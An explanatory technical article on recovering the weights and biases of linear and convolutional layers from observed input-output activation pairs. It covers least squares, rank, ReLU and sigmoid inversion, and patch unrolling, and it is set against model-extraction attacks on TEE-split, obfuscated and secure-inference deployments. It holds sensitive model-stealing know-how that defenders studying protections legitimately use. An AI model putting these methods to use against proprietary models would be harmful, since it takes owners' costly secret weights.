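# Recovering linear and convolutional layers exactly from their observed inputs and outputs

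## Where a layer's inputs and outputs become visible

A neural network computes its answer in steps called layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by stored weights, adds stored constants called biases, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. Companies often keep them secret, but the numbers passed from one layer to the next, called activations, are sometimes much easier to observe. The weighted part of a layer is linear, so each observed input and its output give a set of linear equations whose unknowns are the weights and biases. An observer who collects enough of these pairs can solve for the weights.

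The smallest case has one weight and one bias, y = wx + b. If the input 1 gives 5 and the input 3 gives 11, subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2w = 6, so w = 3 and b = 2. The same principle applies to a layer in a working network, though it may have a million unknowns instead of two, and the observations may be noisy or too similar.

### What a layer computes

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues define a layer as a linear operation followed by a nonlinear one. The linear operation, called a linear layer when taken on its own, computes y = Wx + b, where x is the incoming activation vector, W the weight matrix and b the bias vector. The layer's width is the number of entries in y. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In a fully connected layer,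 every output entry depends on every input entry, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and 1,000 biases. A convolutional layer, common in image models, has far fewer because it applies one small array of weights, perhaps 3 by 3 or 5 by 5, at every position of its input. An activation pair is one input x and the y that the layer computed for it.

Access to such pairs matters because a network's final outputs can reveal very little about it. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some two-layer networks of width 3k take on the order of p^k queries to recover from their final outputs alone, where p is the number of values that one input feature can take. These networks give a non-zero output on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and in the worst case one has to search for those inputs. For images with 256 brightness levels and k = 10 (width 30), that is about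 10^24 queries. An observer with pairs from each layer doesn't need this search, and the number of pairs needed grows with the size of the layer's input, not exponentially.

### Secret weights on other people's hardware

Owners keep a model's weights secret for two reasons. First, weights are expensive to produce. Jagielski and colleagues cited a 340-million-parameter Google model whose hardware cost 61,000 dollars per training run, and noted that searching for a good design often costs more than the final run. Second, weights help an attacker mount other attacks, such as finding inputs that fool the model or evidence that a particular record was in the training data.

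A company that runs its model only on its own servers can keep the weights there, but many models now run elsewhere. Running a language model on a phone keeps personal data on the device, avoids network delay and lowers the provider's inference costs (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *TZ-LLM*). But the phone's owner can take control of its operating system and read its memory. Citing an earlier study, *TZ-LLM* reports that most mobile apps don't protect their models at all, and that the rest encrypt the model file but leave the weights unencrypted in memory during use. *Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for navigation and home-monitoring models on third-party devices.

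*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) measured how much an attacker gains from reading the weights of image classifiers. It compared copies made with the full weights against copies trained only on the labels the classifiers returned for a small number of queries. The copies made with the weights were on average 4.28 times as accurate.

The usual hardware defense is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the device's owner cannot read, even with control of the operating system. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, Intel's TDX protects a whole virtual machine, and Arm's TrustZone, which is common on phones, divides the hardware into a secure and an ordinary side. Some TEEs can sign the code they are running, and a model owner can check that signature with the manufacturer's public key before releasing the model's decryption key.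 Some attacks can read secrets from timing, power use or other physical traces, but most work on splitting models treats the TEE as secure.

### What it costs to put the whole model inside

The simplest design runs every layer in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at up to 50 times, a figure that goes back to *Slalom* (2018), in which Tramèr and Boneh found that an unprotected GPU had at least 50 times the throughput of an SGX enclave. Enclaves then had 128 MB of protected memory, while VGG16, a standard image network, has about 550 MB of weights, so the processor had to keep moving data in and out. Extra threads brought no noticeable gain, and the enclave had no GPU. On a desktop with a GTX 1080 graphics card, Zhang and colleagues found that moving the whole model into SGX cut throughput from 495 to 6.6 images a second for AlexNet, from 289 to 7.7 for ResNet18, and from 103 to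 1.55 for VGG16, slowdowns of about 37 to 76 times.

Most of that loss comes from giving up the GPU, and little from the isolation itself. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models in current Intel TEEs and found that throughput fell by under 10% compared with running them unprotected on the same processor. On an NVIDIA H100, a server GPU with its own confidential mode, it fell by 4 to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports larger losses on the same GPU, 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, still far below a factor of 50.

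Ordinary devices do not contain such a GPU. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the price of an H100 in June 2024 as about 30,000 dollars, compared with less than 2,000 for a GeForce RTX 4090, which has no confidential mode. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reported in August 2026 that mature support was still largely confined to recent NVIDIA server hardware. Phones may use another approach. The TZ-LLM prototype runs the complete language model under protection by letting the secure side of an Arm board temporarily use the ordinary side's neural accelerator. Compared with an unprotected baseline, decoding was 1.3 to 4.9% slower on average, and the first token took 5.2 to 28.3% longer to arrive. Such a design leaves no activations in unprotected memory. Where neither kind of hardware support exists, designers divide the model.

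### Two ways of dividing a model

Designers usually divide the work according to how much computation each step takes. In VGG16 the nonlinear functions take about 1.5% of the computation on a single processor thread, according to Tramèr and Boneh, and nearly all the rest is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well. The nonlinear functions are also hard to compute on disguised data. Designs differ in where they put the secret weights, and this determines whether a layer's inputs and outputs are visible.

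Some designs keep only the layers considered sensitive in the trusted execution environment (TEE) and run the others on the GPU with their weights in plain form. DarkneTZ protects layers near the output, while Serdab protects layers near the input. Unless the designer masks the activations, they cross the TEE boundary in the clear, and whoever controls the device can record what enters and leaves the TEE. Li and colleagues point out that if the TEE holds a convolutional layer whose input and output are both unprotected, an observer can collect input-output pairs and reconstruct the weights by solving a linear equation.

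What the observer can recover depends on which layers are protected and what they return. If the protected part holds several layers with nonlinear functions between them, the equations are no longer linear, and an attacker would normally use the pairs as training data for an imitation. If it holds a linear layer followed by ReLU, only the positive outputs give exact equations. If it holds the last layer and returns only the predicted class, the observer sees the input but very little of the output. Returning only the label is common in practice, and all 24 Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked did so. SOTER, Shen and colleagues' system, keeps randomly chosen layers in the TEE and multiplies the weights of the others by secret scaling factors before sending them to the GPU. Because someone watching the intermediate results could, in some configurations, deduce those factors, SOTER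 scales the intermediate results as well.

**Disguised layers on the GPU.** The other arrangement runs the linear layers on the GPU and keeps the nonlinear steps inside the TEE. The TEE disguises the weight matrix W, the GPU multiplies the input by the disguised matrix, and the TEE undoes the disguise on the result. Suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the input is (1, 1), so the true output is (3, 7). The TEE scales the first row by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them, giving (15, 20) and (2, 4). The GPU returns (35, 6). The TEE swaps the entries back and divides them by 2 and 5 to recover (3, 7).

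Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that an observer of the GPU in this arrangement sees the released input, the disguised weights and their product. W and the corrected output stay inside the TEE. Solving for the weights from these inputs and products recovers only the disguised matrix, which the observer could already read from GPU memory. But if the TEE applies ReLU to the corrected output and releases the result unmasked as the next layer's input, the observer sees the output's positive entries. Some designs therefore mask the activations too.

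The disguise itself can be weak. Adding independent random noise to every weight would hide W well, but the TEE would then have to multiply the input by the noise matrix to subtract its effect, which takes as much computation as the original multiplication. Designers therefore use transformations that need less computation, but these preserve structure in the weights. Liu and colleagues attacked one such scheme, ArrowCloak, using only the disguised weights and the public model from which the owner had started. Across six combinations of model and task, they matched 99.92 to 100% of the disguised weight vectors to their public counterparts. This is a serious failure, but the attack compares two sets of weights and uses no activation pairs.

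### Other places where pairs or outputs appear

Input-output pairs can also become visible without a TEE. In secure inference, a client and a server use cryptography so that the client does not learn the model and the server does not learn the client's data. Nonlinear steps take 75 to 90% of the running time, according to measurements cited in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Some protocols therefore let the client compute these steps on unencrypted values, which makes inference tens of times faster. The client then sees the output of one linear layer and computes the input to the next, so it learns the inputs and outputs of the server's secret layers unless the protocol disguises these values, for instance by shuffling their entries.

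A model can also consist of a public encoder (a freely downloadable network that turns an image or a text into a vector) with a small private layer on top. eNNclave, one of the TEE designs, has this form, though Zhang and colleagues measured an average accuracy drop of 34% when the public layers replaced the owner's. Anyone can run the public encoder on an image of their choice and compute the vector that enters the private layer, without tapping the device. If the service returns the layer's scores for that image, they also have the matching output.

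An online service may return a model's scores while keeping the whole model on its own servers. The last layer's outputs are then visible but its inputs are not, so there are no input-output pairs. The outputs alone can still reveal a language model's hidden width and part of its final matrix.

### What "exact" can mean

Claims of exact recovery use "exact" in more than one sense. In the strictest sense, the recovered weights equal the true ones to the last stored bit. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 0.1 are about 0.0000000075 apart, so a computed weight must be within half that distance of the true one to round to it. The next sense is equality up to numerical error, where the equations fully determine the weights and any difference comes only from rounding in the data and the arithmetic.

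Equality up to a relabelling is the loosest meaning of exact recovery. If two layers have ReLU between them, swapping two rows of the first weight matrix, the matching two entries of its bias vector, and the corresponding two columns of the second matrix leaves the final output unchanged for every input. So does multiplying a row and its bias by some positive c and dividing the corresponding column of the next matrix by c. Jagielski and colleagues concluded that nobody can determine the original weights of a ReLU network from its final outputs, and that the best possible result is a member of a family of networks that behave identically. When they say that their own attack recovers a two-layer network exactly, they mean that it recovers a member of this family.

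This ambiguity disappears when an observer sees a single layer's inputs and outputs with the entries in their true order, because moving a row of W would move an entry of the output. It returns when the entries are shuffled. Li, Wang and colleagues recovered layers of Pythia-70m and GPT-2 only up to an unknown reordering of rows and columns, with a summed absolute error (the L1 norm) between 10^-4 and 10^-2. Apart from that error, the recovered weights compute the same function as the originals.

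### Rank and singular values

The equations determine the weights only if the observed inputs are varied enough. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and no bias, and the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 4) give the outputs 5 and 10. The second input is twice the first, so the second equation repeats the first, and the weights (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) all fit both observations.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows, or equivalently its columns, that are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first. Recovering two unknown weights requires inputs of rank 2.

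Singular values give the same information in graded form. A two-by-two matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes. The matrix above sends the vector (1, 2) to (5, 10), which is five times as long, and sends (2, -1) to zero. Its singular values are therefore 5 and 0. The rank is always the number of singular values above zero, so here it is 1. Because the matrix sends (2, -1) to zero, adding any multiple of (2, -1) to a set of weights that fits gives another set that fits.

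If the second input changes from (2, 4) to (2, 4.1), the singular values become about 5.08 and 0.02, the rank is 2, and the outputs 5 and 10.2 uniquely determine the weights as (1, 2). But if the second output is recorded as 10.1 instead of 10.2, the solution becomes (3, 1). An error of one per cent in a single output triples one weight and halves the other.

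## Solving for the weights and biases of a linear layer

Suppose an observer has recorded n input-output pairs from a linear layer y = Wx + b with d inputs and m outputs. Let the inputs be the rows of a matrix X and the matching outputs the rows of a matrix Y. The bias is the same for every input, so it acts like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Adding a column of ones to X gives the known matrix A = [X 1], and the whole layer becomes one matrix equation, Y = AP. Each column of the unknown matrix P holds one output unit's d weights with its bias below them, so the first d rows of P are the transpose of W.

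Least squares chooses the P that minimizes the sum of the squared entries of Y - AP. At the minimum, the errors have a zero inner product with every column of A, because otherwise a small change to P would reduce the sum further. This gives A^T(Y - AP) = 0, or A^T A P = A^T Y, called the normal equations. If the columns of A are linearly independent, A^T A has an inverse and the solution is P = (A^T A)^-1 A^T Y. The matrix (A^T A)^-1 A^T is the pseudoinverse of A, written A^+. When A^T A has no inverse, A^+ still exists, but many choices of P fit equally well, and A^+ Y is the one with the smallest norm, which may not be the true P.

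Without noise, Y equals A times the true parameters. When the columns of A are linearly independent, A^+ A is the identity matrix, so the formula returns the true parameters exactly.

Each column of Y depends on only one column of P, because each output unit has its own weights and bias. Recovering the layer therefore splits into m separate regressions that share the matrix A. The same pseudoinverse solves all of them, and the number of input-output pairs needed does not grow with the number of outputs. An observer who sees only some of the output entries can still solve for the rows of W that produce them.

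For example, a layer with weights w = (2, -1) and bias b = 3 maps the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the outputs 3, 5 and 2. The rows of A are (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the normal equations are w1 + b = 5, w2 + b = 2 and w1 + w2 + 3b = 10. Substituting the first two into the last gives 7 + b = 10, so b = 3, w1 = 2 and w2 = -1. These inputs also allow a shortcut, since the zero input returns the bias alone and each of the others returns the bias plus one weight. If the layer has a second output unit, with outputs 1, 1 and 5 for the same inputs, A is unchanged and the solution for that unit is weights (0, 4) and bias 1.

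### How many pairs determine the layer

Without noise, recovering the layer takes at least d + 1 pairs, and d + 1 are enough if their inputs are affinely independent. Inputs are affinely independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. For example, three inputs are affinely independent if they do not lie on one line, and four if they do not lie on one plane. Equivalently, the rows of A, which are the inputs with a 1 appended, are linearly independent.

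A set of d + 1 such inputs is enough because it makes A square and invertible, so P = A^-1 Y. With fewer, some nonzero vector v and number c satisfy v·x + c = 0 for every observed input x. Adding v to a unit's weights and c to its bias then changes none of the observed outputs, so the observer cannot tell the two sets of parameters apart. In the small example, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) give 3, 5 and 7. These determine the bias and the first weight, but the second weight could be anything.

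*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the same count of d + 1 for models with a single linear unit, if the inputs are linearly independent. This condition must refer to the inputs with the 1 appended, because d + 1 vectors in a d-dimensional space can't be linearly independent.

Someone who can choose the inputs can use the zero vector and the d unit vectors, as in the small example. *Structured matrix recovery from matrix-vector products* (Halikias and Townsend, 2022) describes this for a matrix without a bias, where N products recover any N-by-N matrix one column at a time. It also cites a result by Otto that, for matrices of this general kind, if one set of inputs determines the matrix, then almost every other set of the same size does too. The observer therefore doesn't have to choose the inputs, because inputs drawn at random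 from a continuous distribution work with probability 1. Activations inside a trained network are not random draws of this sort and may not span the input space.

Choosing the inputs matters much more when the outputs are coarse. In *Privacy*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Ozer and Yun (2026) consider a line through the origin that labels each point on the unit circle 0 or 1. Learning the line to within an angle ε takes on the order of 1/ε random points but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones, because each chosen point can halve the remaining range of angles. A linear layer returns full numbers instead of labels, so random inputs do as well as chosen ones.

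### A layer of a language model

Each block of the small GPT-2 language model contains a linear layer that turns 768 numbers into 3,072. It has 768 × 3,072 = 2,359,296 weights and 3,072 biases, or 2,362,368 unknowns. Each input-output pair gives 3,072 equations, one for each output, so 769 pairs give exactly as many equations as unknowns and determine every parameter if the inputs are affinely independent. The next linear layer, which turns the 3,072 numbers back into 768, has slightly fewer parameters (2,360,064) but needs 3,073 pairs, because the number of pairs required depends only on the input width.

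Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass one vector per token through every block. So each token supplies one input-output pair for each linear layer in the blocks. A text of 769 tokens, about a page, gives 769 pairs for each of GPT-2's twelve 768-to-3,072 layers. Processing the same text again adds no new information, because the activations are the same.

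GPT-2 does not quite meet the condition on the inputs. A normalization step just before this layer subtracts each vector's mean, so the inputs lie in a set with 767 dimensions instead of 768. One combination of each unit's weights and bias therefore cannot be determined, no matter how long the text is, but it does not affect the layer's output for any input the model can produce.

When Li and colleagues attacked shuffled activations in GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, each query gave them one activation vector at every depth of the model. They used far more queries than the minimum: 16 times the model's largest layer dimension, or 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m. Their method for undoing the shuffling required nearly identical inputs, which magnify small errors in the solution.

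### Checking the answer on other pairs

If the observer has exactly d + 1 pairs, a perfect fit is not evidence that the recovered weights and biases are correct. When A is square and invertible, the system has an exact solution for any outputs, even if the layer is not linear or the outputs are matched with the wrong inputs. The observer can check the recovered weights and biases by using them to predict the outputs of pairs not used to solve for them.

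In the small example, the recovered weights predict an output of 4 for the input (2, 3), and a recorded output of 4 supports them. Now suppose the device applies a ReLU before it releases the output. The first three outputs were all positive, so the ReLU would leave them unchanged and the solution would be the same. For the input (0, 5), however, the weights predict -2 and the observer would record 0, so this one held-out pair is enough to show that the layer is not purely linear.

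Testing a recovered layer on held-out pairs can't reveal an error in a direction that is missing from both the held-out inputs and the inputs used for solving. If every input lies on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 0), a check at (3, 0) succeeds even if the recovered second weight is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues therefore measured agreement between a model and its copy both on test data that resembled the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. In one experiment, they copied a small neural network using 1,112 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on 98.17% of the test data but only 94.32% of the uniform inputs.

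### Low-rank and sparse weights

A low-rank weight matrix takes as many pairs to determine as any other matrix of the same size, even though it has far fewer free numbers. Take a layer without a bias whose weight matrix has rank 1, so that W = ua^T, where u has one entry for each output and a has one for each input. The output is u multiplied by the single number a·x. The first pair with a nonzero output gives u up to its scale, which can be fixed arbitrarily because only the product ua^T matters. Each pair, including the first, then gives the value of a·x, which is only one equation about a, however many outputs the layer has. Since a has d unknown entries, the observer needs d pairs.

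A rank-1 W in a 768-to-3,072 layer has only 3,839 free parameters, and two input-output pairs already give 6,144 equations. Determining the layer still takes 768 pairs, because nearly all the equations within a pair are redundant.

The argument extends to higher ranks. With fewer than d inputs, some nonzero vector v is orthogonal to all of them. Adding uv^T to W, where u is any nonzero column of W, changes no observed output and does not raise the rank. Halikias and Townsend proved a more general result that also allows products with the transpose W^T. An N-by-N matrix W of rank k can be recovered from k products with W and k with W^T, but even N - 1 products with W alone are never enough, as *Operator learning without the adjoint* (2024) stresses.

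Settling for an approximation does not help either. *Transpose-free linear algebra* (Halikias, Hochstenbach and Townsend, 2026) proves that any method guaranteed to find a near-best rank-k approximation of every n-by-n matrix from forward products alone needs n of them, even if it picks each input after seeing the earlier outputs. An observer of a model in use sees only forward products. Training also multiplies by W^T to work out how each weight should change, so an observer of training could sometimes manage with fewer products.

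The number of queries needed depends on the input width. Li and colleagues say this in one place, but in another they base the number on the rank of the weight matrix. The width and rank differ for GPT-2's 3,072-to-768 layer, where the input width is 3,072 but the rank is at most 768. The paper's experiments used enough queries for the difference not to matter.

Sparse weights, by contrast, can reduce the number of pairs needed. Each output unit is a separate regression, and if the observer knows that a unit uses only s particular inputs, the other weights drop out of its equations. Then s + 1 pairs are enough to find its weights and bias, provided they vary enough in those s inputs. Halikias and Townsend show that, without biases, one matrix-vector product recovers a diagonal matrix, where each output depends on one input. Three recover a tridiagonal matrix, where each output depends on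 its own input and the two neighboring ones. The three inputs can be (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...) and its two shifted versions, so that each output contains one weight at a time.

A known pattern of zeros reduces the number of input-output pairs needed to recover a layer because it constrains the weights linearly. Low rank alone does not help in this way, since a condition on rank is not linear and doesn't identify which directions of the input space the layer ignores. An observer who knew those directions could recover a rank-k matrix from k pairs.

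If the observer knows that each unit has at most s nonzero weights, but not where they are, 2s + 1 pairs in general position leave only one such solution, because two such sets of weights can differ in at most 2s places, plus the bias. A unit with 10 nonzero weights out of 768 would need 21 pairs instead of 769. Finding the solution is harder, since there are about 2 × 10^22 ways to place the 10 weights. A common alternative to searching is to choose the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values, which usually finds the right one but needs more pairs. Few trained layers are this sparse unless someone has deliberately removed weights, though convolutional layers have zeros in known positions by design, and they also share weights.

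### Activation functions that can be inverted

The observer often sees a layer's output only after the nonlinear function has been applied. If the function is one-to-one, the observer can undo it and solve the linear equations as before. The sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^-t), maps every number to a value p between 0 and 1, and its inverse is ln(p/(1 - p)). Tanh maps to values between -1 and 1 and has a similar inverse. In the small example, a sigmoid would turn the outputs 3, 5 and 2 into 0.9526, 0.9933 and 0.8808, and the inverse recovers the originals apart from rounding error. This error grows where the function is nearly flat. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any number above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, whose inverse is infinite.

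Tramèr and colleagues used this inversion in 2016 to copy models from commercial prediction services. These services returned probabilities for a customer's input but often didn't let the customer download the model. Many of the models were logistic regressions, a linear unit followed by a sigmoid, so each returned probability gave one linear equation. The researchers trained such models on six two-class data sets and solved for each model's parameters from d + 1 predictions. Every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs tested, and the probabilities differed by less than 10^-9. Copying a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's minimum price of 50 cents per thousand queries.

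They also tested the method on Amazon's live service, against models they had trained there. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying a model trained on the Adult census data took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds.

A model with more than two classes usually ends in a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and normalizes them to sum to 1. Tramèr and colleagues treated the resulting equations as nonlinear and solved them by numerical optimization. For a model with 105 input features and five classes, 265 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test data, and 530 queries, one for each unknown, gave full agreement. However, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is again linear in the input. Exact probabilities for 106 affinely independent inputs would therefore determine the weights and biases, except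 that adding the same weights and bias to every class leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The method worked less well once the model had a hidden layer. With 20 hidden units, the same task had 2,225 unknowns, and the optimization could settle on a wrong solution. The copy reached 99.96% agreement on test data only after 11,125 queries. An observer with the inputs and outputs of both linear layers would need 106 pairs for the first and 21 for the second, and the same 106 inputs could supply both sets. The method needed more queries because it used only the network's inputs and final outputs.

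Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2023), in *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, extended the idea to parts of a network. They studied organizations that train a model together and want to measure each one's contribution without revealing their data or models. Their definition of an equation-solving attack covers any run of consecutive layers, from the input of the first to the output of the last, and they call it a single-layer attack when the run is a single layer. To prevent single-layer attacks, their protocol never gives one participant both the input and the output of the same layer. They also point out that someone who has the weights and the outputs may be able to solve for the private input data.

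### ReLU and other partly invertible functions

If a ReLU follows the layer, a positive output still equals w·x + b, but a zero means only that w·x + b was not positive. The observer can therefore solve for each unit's weights and bias as before, using only that unit's positive outputs.

Treating a ReLU's zero as an ordinary output gives wrong weights. In the small example with a ReLU, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 5) give the outputs 3, 5, 2 and 0. Solving from the three positive outputs returns the correct weights (2, -1) and bias 3, while least squares on all four returns weights of about (2.19, -0.57) and a bias of about 2.81.

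After zeros are dropped, the units no longer share one matrix A, because each is positive on a different set of inputs. Each unit needs d + 1 affinely independent inputs on which it is positive, so a unit that is positive on a tenth of the inputs needs about ten times as many pairs as it would without the ReLU, or roughly 7,690 when the input width is 768. If a unit is never positive, the observer learns almost nothing about its weights, but its output is always zero.

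GELU, the function GPT-2 uses instead of ReLU, is invertible for positive outputs too. As its input decreases from zero, its output falls to about -0.17 and then rises back toward zero, so two different values of w·x + b give the same negative output.

Exact recovery can be possible even when a few outputs are badly wrong. *ReLU Regression with Massart Noise* (2021) gives an algorithm that exactly recovers the weights of a single ReLU unit from partly corrupted outputs, provided the inputs are not confined to a subspace. Each output has a probability below one half of being one that an adversary may replace, and the rest are exact.

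Small errors in every output cause a different problem if they enter before the ReLU. Suppose the errors are random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When w·x + b is 3, almost every output is positive, and the positive outputs average 3.00. When w·x + b is 0, half of the outputs are positive, and those average 0.80. When it is -1, about one in six is positive, and those average 0.53. Keeping only positive outputs therefore favors samples with positive errors, which is called selection bias. The average of the kept outputs falls too slowly as w·x + b decreases, so a regression on them tends to make the weights too small.

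*Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (2020) treats this as truncated regression, in which a sample appears in the data only if its output falls within a certain range. Its estimation method accounts for the missing samples and can learn the weights of a layer with such errors. If the errors come only from rounding, they are tiny, and the statistical bias affects only inputs for which w·x + b is very close to zero.

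### Two linear layers with nothing between them

If the observer sees the input of one linear layer and the output of the next, and no nonlinear function separates them, the two act as a single linear layer. The output is W2(W1 x + b1) + b2, which equals (W2 W1)x + (W2 b1 + b2). The equations determine the product W2 W1 and the combined bias, but not the separate matrices. For example, scalar weights of 2 and 3 have the same product as weights of 1 and 6. More generally, for any invertible matrix A, replacing W1 with A W1 and W2 with W2 A⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged.

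A ReLU between the layers makes the equations harder to solve but removes most of this ambiguity. As Ozer and Yun explain, the ReLU has no effect on inputs that make every hidden unit positive, so the observer again sees only the product. Other inputs switch some units off. For example, the gradient of f(x) = 2 ReLU(x1) + 3 ReLU(x2) is (2, 3) where both inputs are positive. When x1 becomes negative, the gradient becomes (0, 3), and the difference, (2, 0), is the contribution of the first hidden unit alone. Ozer and Yun's notes describe a method that searches along a line through the input space for points where the slope of the output changes and recovers one hidden unit from each. The method requires the hidden units' weight vectors to be linearly independent.

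*Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* (2018) gives an algorithm that recovers both layers from noise-free data with Gaussian inputs, up to the reordering and positive scaling of hidden units that leave a ReLU network's output unchanged. It first finds approximate weights, then solves a system of linear equations to make them exact.

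## Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer computes the same linear function at every position of its input, so one activation pair gives many equations about the same few weights. The input is a stack of grids called channels, such as the red, green and blue values of an image. To compute one number in an output channel, the layer multiplies each value in the patch of input under the kernel (its small array of weights) by the matching weight, sums the products over all input channels and adds a bias.

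Recovering a convolutional layer becomes an ordinary regression if the observer cuts the input into patches, flattens each patch into a row, and pairs the row with the output at that position. Grosse and Martens (2016), in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, write the layer this way and add a column of ones for the bias. Many convolution libraries build the same matrix of patches to speed up the computation. With the rows stacked into A, and each output channel's weights and bias in one column of P, the layer is again Y = AP. Every output channel uses the same patches, so one pseudoinverse of A solves for all of them.

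For example, one input of four numbers is enough to determine a layer with a single channel, a kernel of length 2 with weights (3, -1), and a bias of 2. The input 1, 2, 4, 3 contains the patches (1, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 3), and the layer returns 3, 4 and 11. The equations for the weights w1 and w2 and the bias b are w1 + 2w2 + b = 3, 2w1 + 4w2 + b = 4 and 4w1 + 3w2 + b = 11. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives b = 2. That leaves w1 + 2w2 = 1 and 4w1 + 3w2 = 9, so w1 = 3 and w2 = -1.

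The same layer is also a linear layer with four inputs and three outputs, whose weight matrix has the rows (3, -1, 0, 0), (0, 3, -1, 0) and (0, 0, 3, -1). An observer who didn't know about the repeated weights and the zeros would need five pairs to solve for the layer. If a layer's input has 64 channels of 56 by 56 values, the unrolled input has 200,704 entries, and the observer would need 200,705 pairs.

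### Stride, padding, dilation and groups

Four settings change which rows the matrix contains. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) defines three of them and gives the resulting output sizes.

The stride is the distance between successive positions of the kernel. A stride of 2 skips every other position in both directions, which removes about three quarters of the rows and leaves the others unchanged.

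Padding surrounds the input with zeros so that the kernel can reach the edges. It adds rows that contain zeros in known places.

Dilation spreads the kernel out by leaving gaps between the positions it reads. A 3 by 3 kernel with dilation 2 spans a 5 by 5 area but reads only 9 of its 25 positions. The rows stay the same length, but their entries come from positions further apart.

A grouped convolution divides the channels into sets, and each output channel depends only on the input channels in its own set. Each group therefore has its own matrix A, with shorter rows. In a depthwise convolution, the extreme case, each output channel depends on a single input channel. *Network Deconvolution* (Ye, Evanusa and colleagues, 2019) builds the patch matrix separately for each group and treats depthwise convolutions and 1 by 1 kernels as special cases. With a 1 by 1 kernel, each row contains the channel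 values at one position, so the layer is a linear layer applied at every position.

Along each axis, an input of size i gives an output of size ⌊(i + 2p - k)/s⌋ + 1, where k is the kernel size, p the padding, s the stride, and the brackets mean rounding down. With dilation d, k + (k - 1)(d - 1) replaces k. Because of the rounding, some input values may not appear in any equation. For example, a 3 by 3 kernel with stride 2 and no padding gives a 2 by 2 output from both a 5 by 5 and a 6 by 6 input, but the kernel never covers the last row and column of the 6 by 6 input.

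### Counting unknowns and equations

A 3 by 3 kernel over 64 input channels has 576 weights, so each output channel has 577 unknowns including the bias. With padding 1 and stride 1, a single 56 by 56 feature map gives 3,136 equations for each output channel, more than five times the number of unknowns. A depthwise 3 by 3 convolution has only 10 unknowns per channel.

| Layer | Unknowns per output channel | Equations per image | Fewest images |
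|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, first layer (3×3 kernel, 3 channels, 224×224) | 28 | 50,176 | 1 |
| 3×3 kernel, 64 channels, 56×56 | 577 | 3,136 | 1 |
| 3×3 depthwise, 56×56 | 10 | 3,136 | 1 |
| AlexNet, second layer (5×5 kernel, 48 channels, 27×27) | 1,201 | 729 | 2 |
| VGG16, last convolutional layer (3×3 kernel, 512 channels, 14×14) | 4,609 | 196 | 24 |

Deeper layers need more images because their grids are smaller and they have more channels. Even the layer in the last row needs fewer images than a fully connected layer with as many weights per output, which would need 4,609. The last column is a lower limit that assumes the equations are all linearly independent.

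### Why equations from one image are worth less

Neighboring patches in natural images can give nearly redundant equations because the patches overlap and their values change slowly from one position to the next. Two 3 by 3 patches one step apart share six of their nine values in every channel. Overlap alone does not make the equations redundant, since the patches in the worked example overlap and still determine the kernel.

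If the input in the example were 1, 2, 3, 4, the patches (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4) would lie on one line, and the layer would return 3, 5 and 7. Weights of (2, 0) with a bias of 1 return the same outputs, so these data do not determine the layer's weights. Continuing the sequence to 5, 6 and beyond does not help, because the new patches lie on the same line. A region of clear sky in an image is even worse, because it repeats one equation hundreds of times.

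Photographs are rarely this regular, so the patch matrix may still have full rank, but some of its singular values can be very small. Ye and colleagues note that its columns are nearly copies of each other, because each is the image shifted by a pixel. They computed the 27 by 27 covariance matrix of the patches entering the first layer of a VGG network, and found that neighboring pixels were more strongly correlated than the three color channels. They also note that this correlation slows gradient descent, which takes tens or hundreds of steps to get close to a blur kernel when solving for it from an image and its blurred copy. Least squares solves the equations directly, but the correlation still magnifies the effect of any errors in the data. Patches from many different images are therefore more useful than the same number from one.

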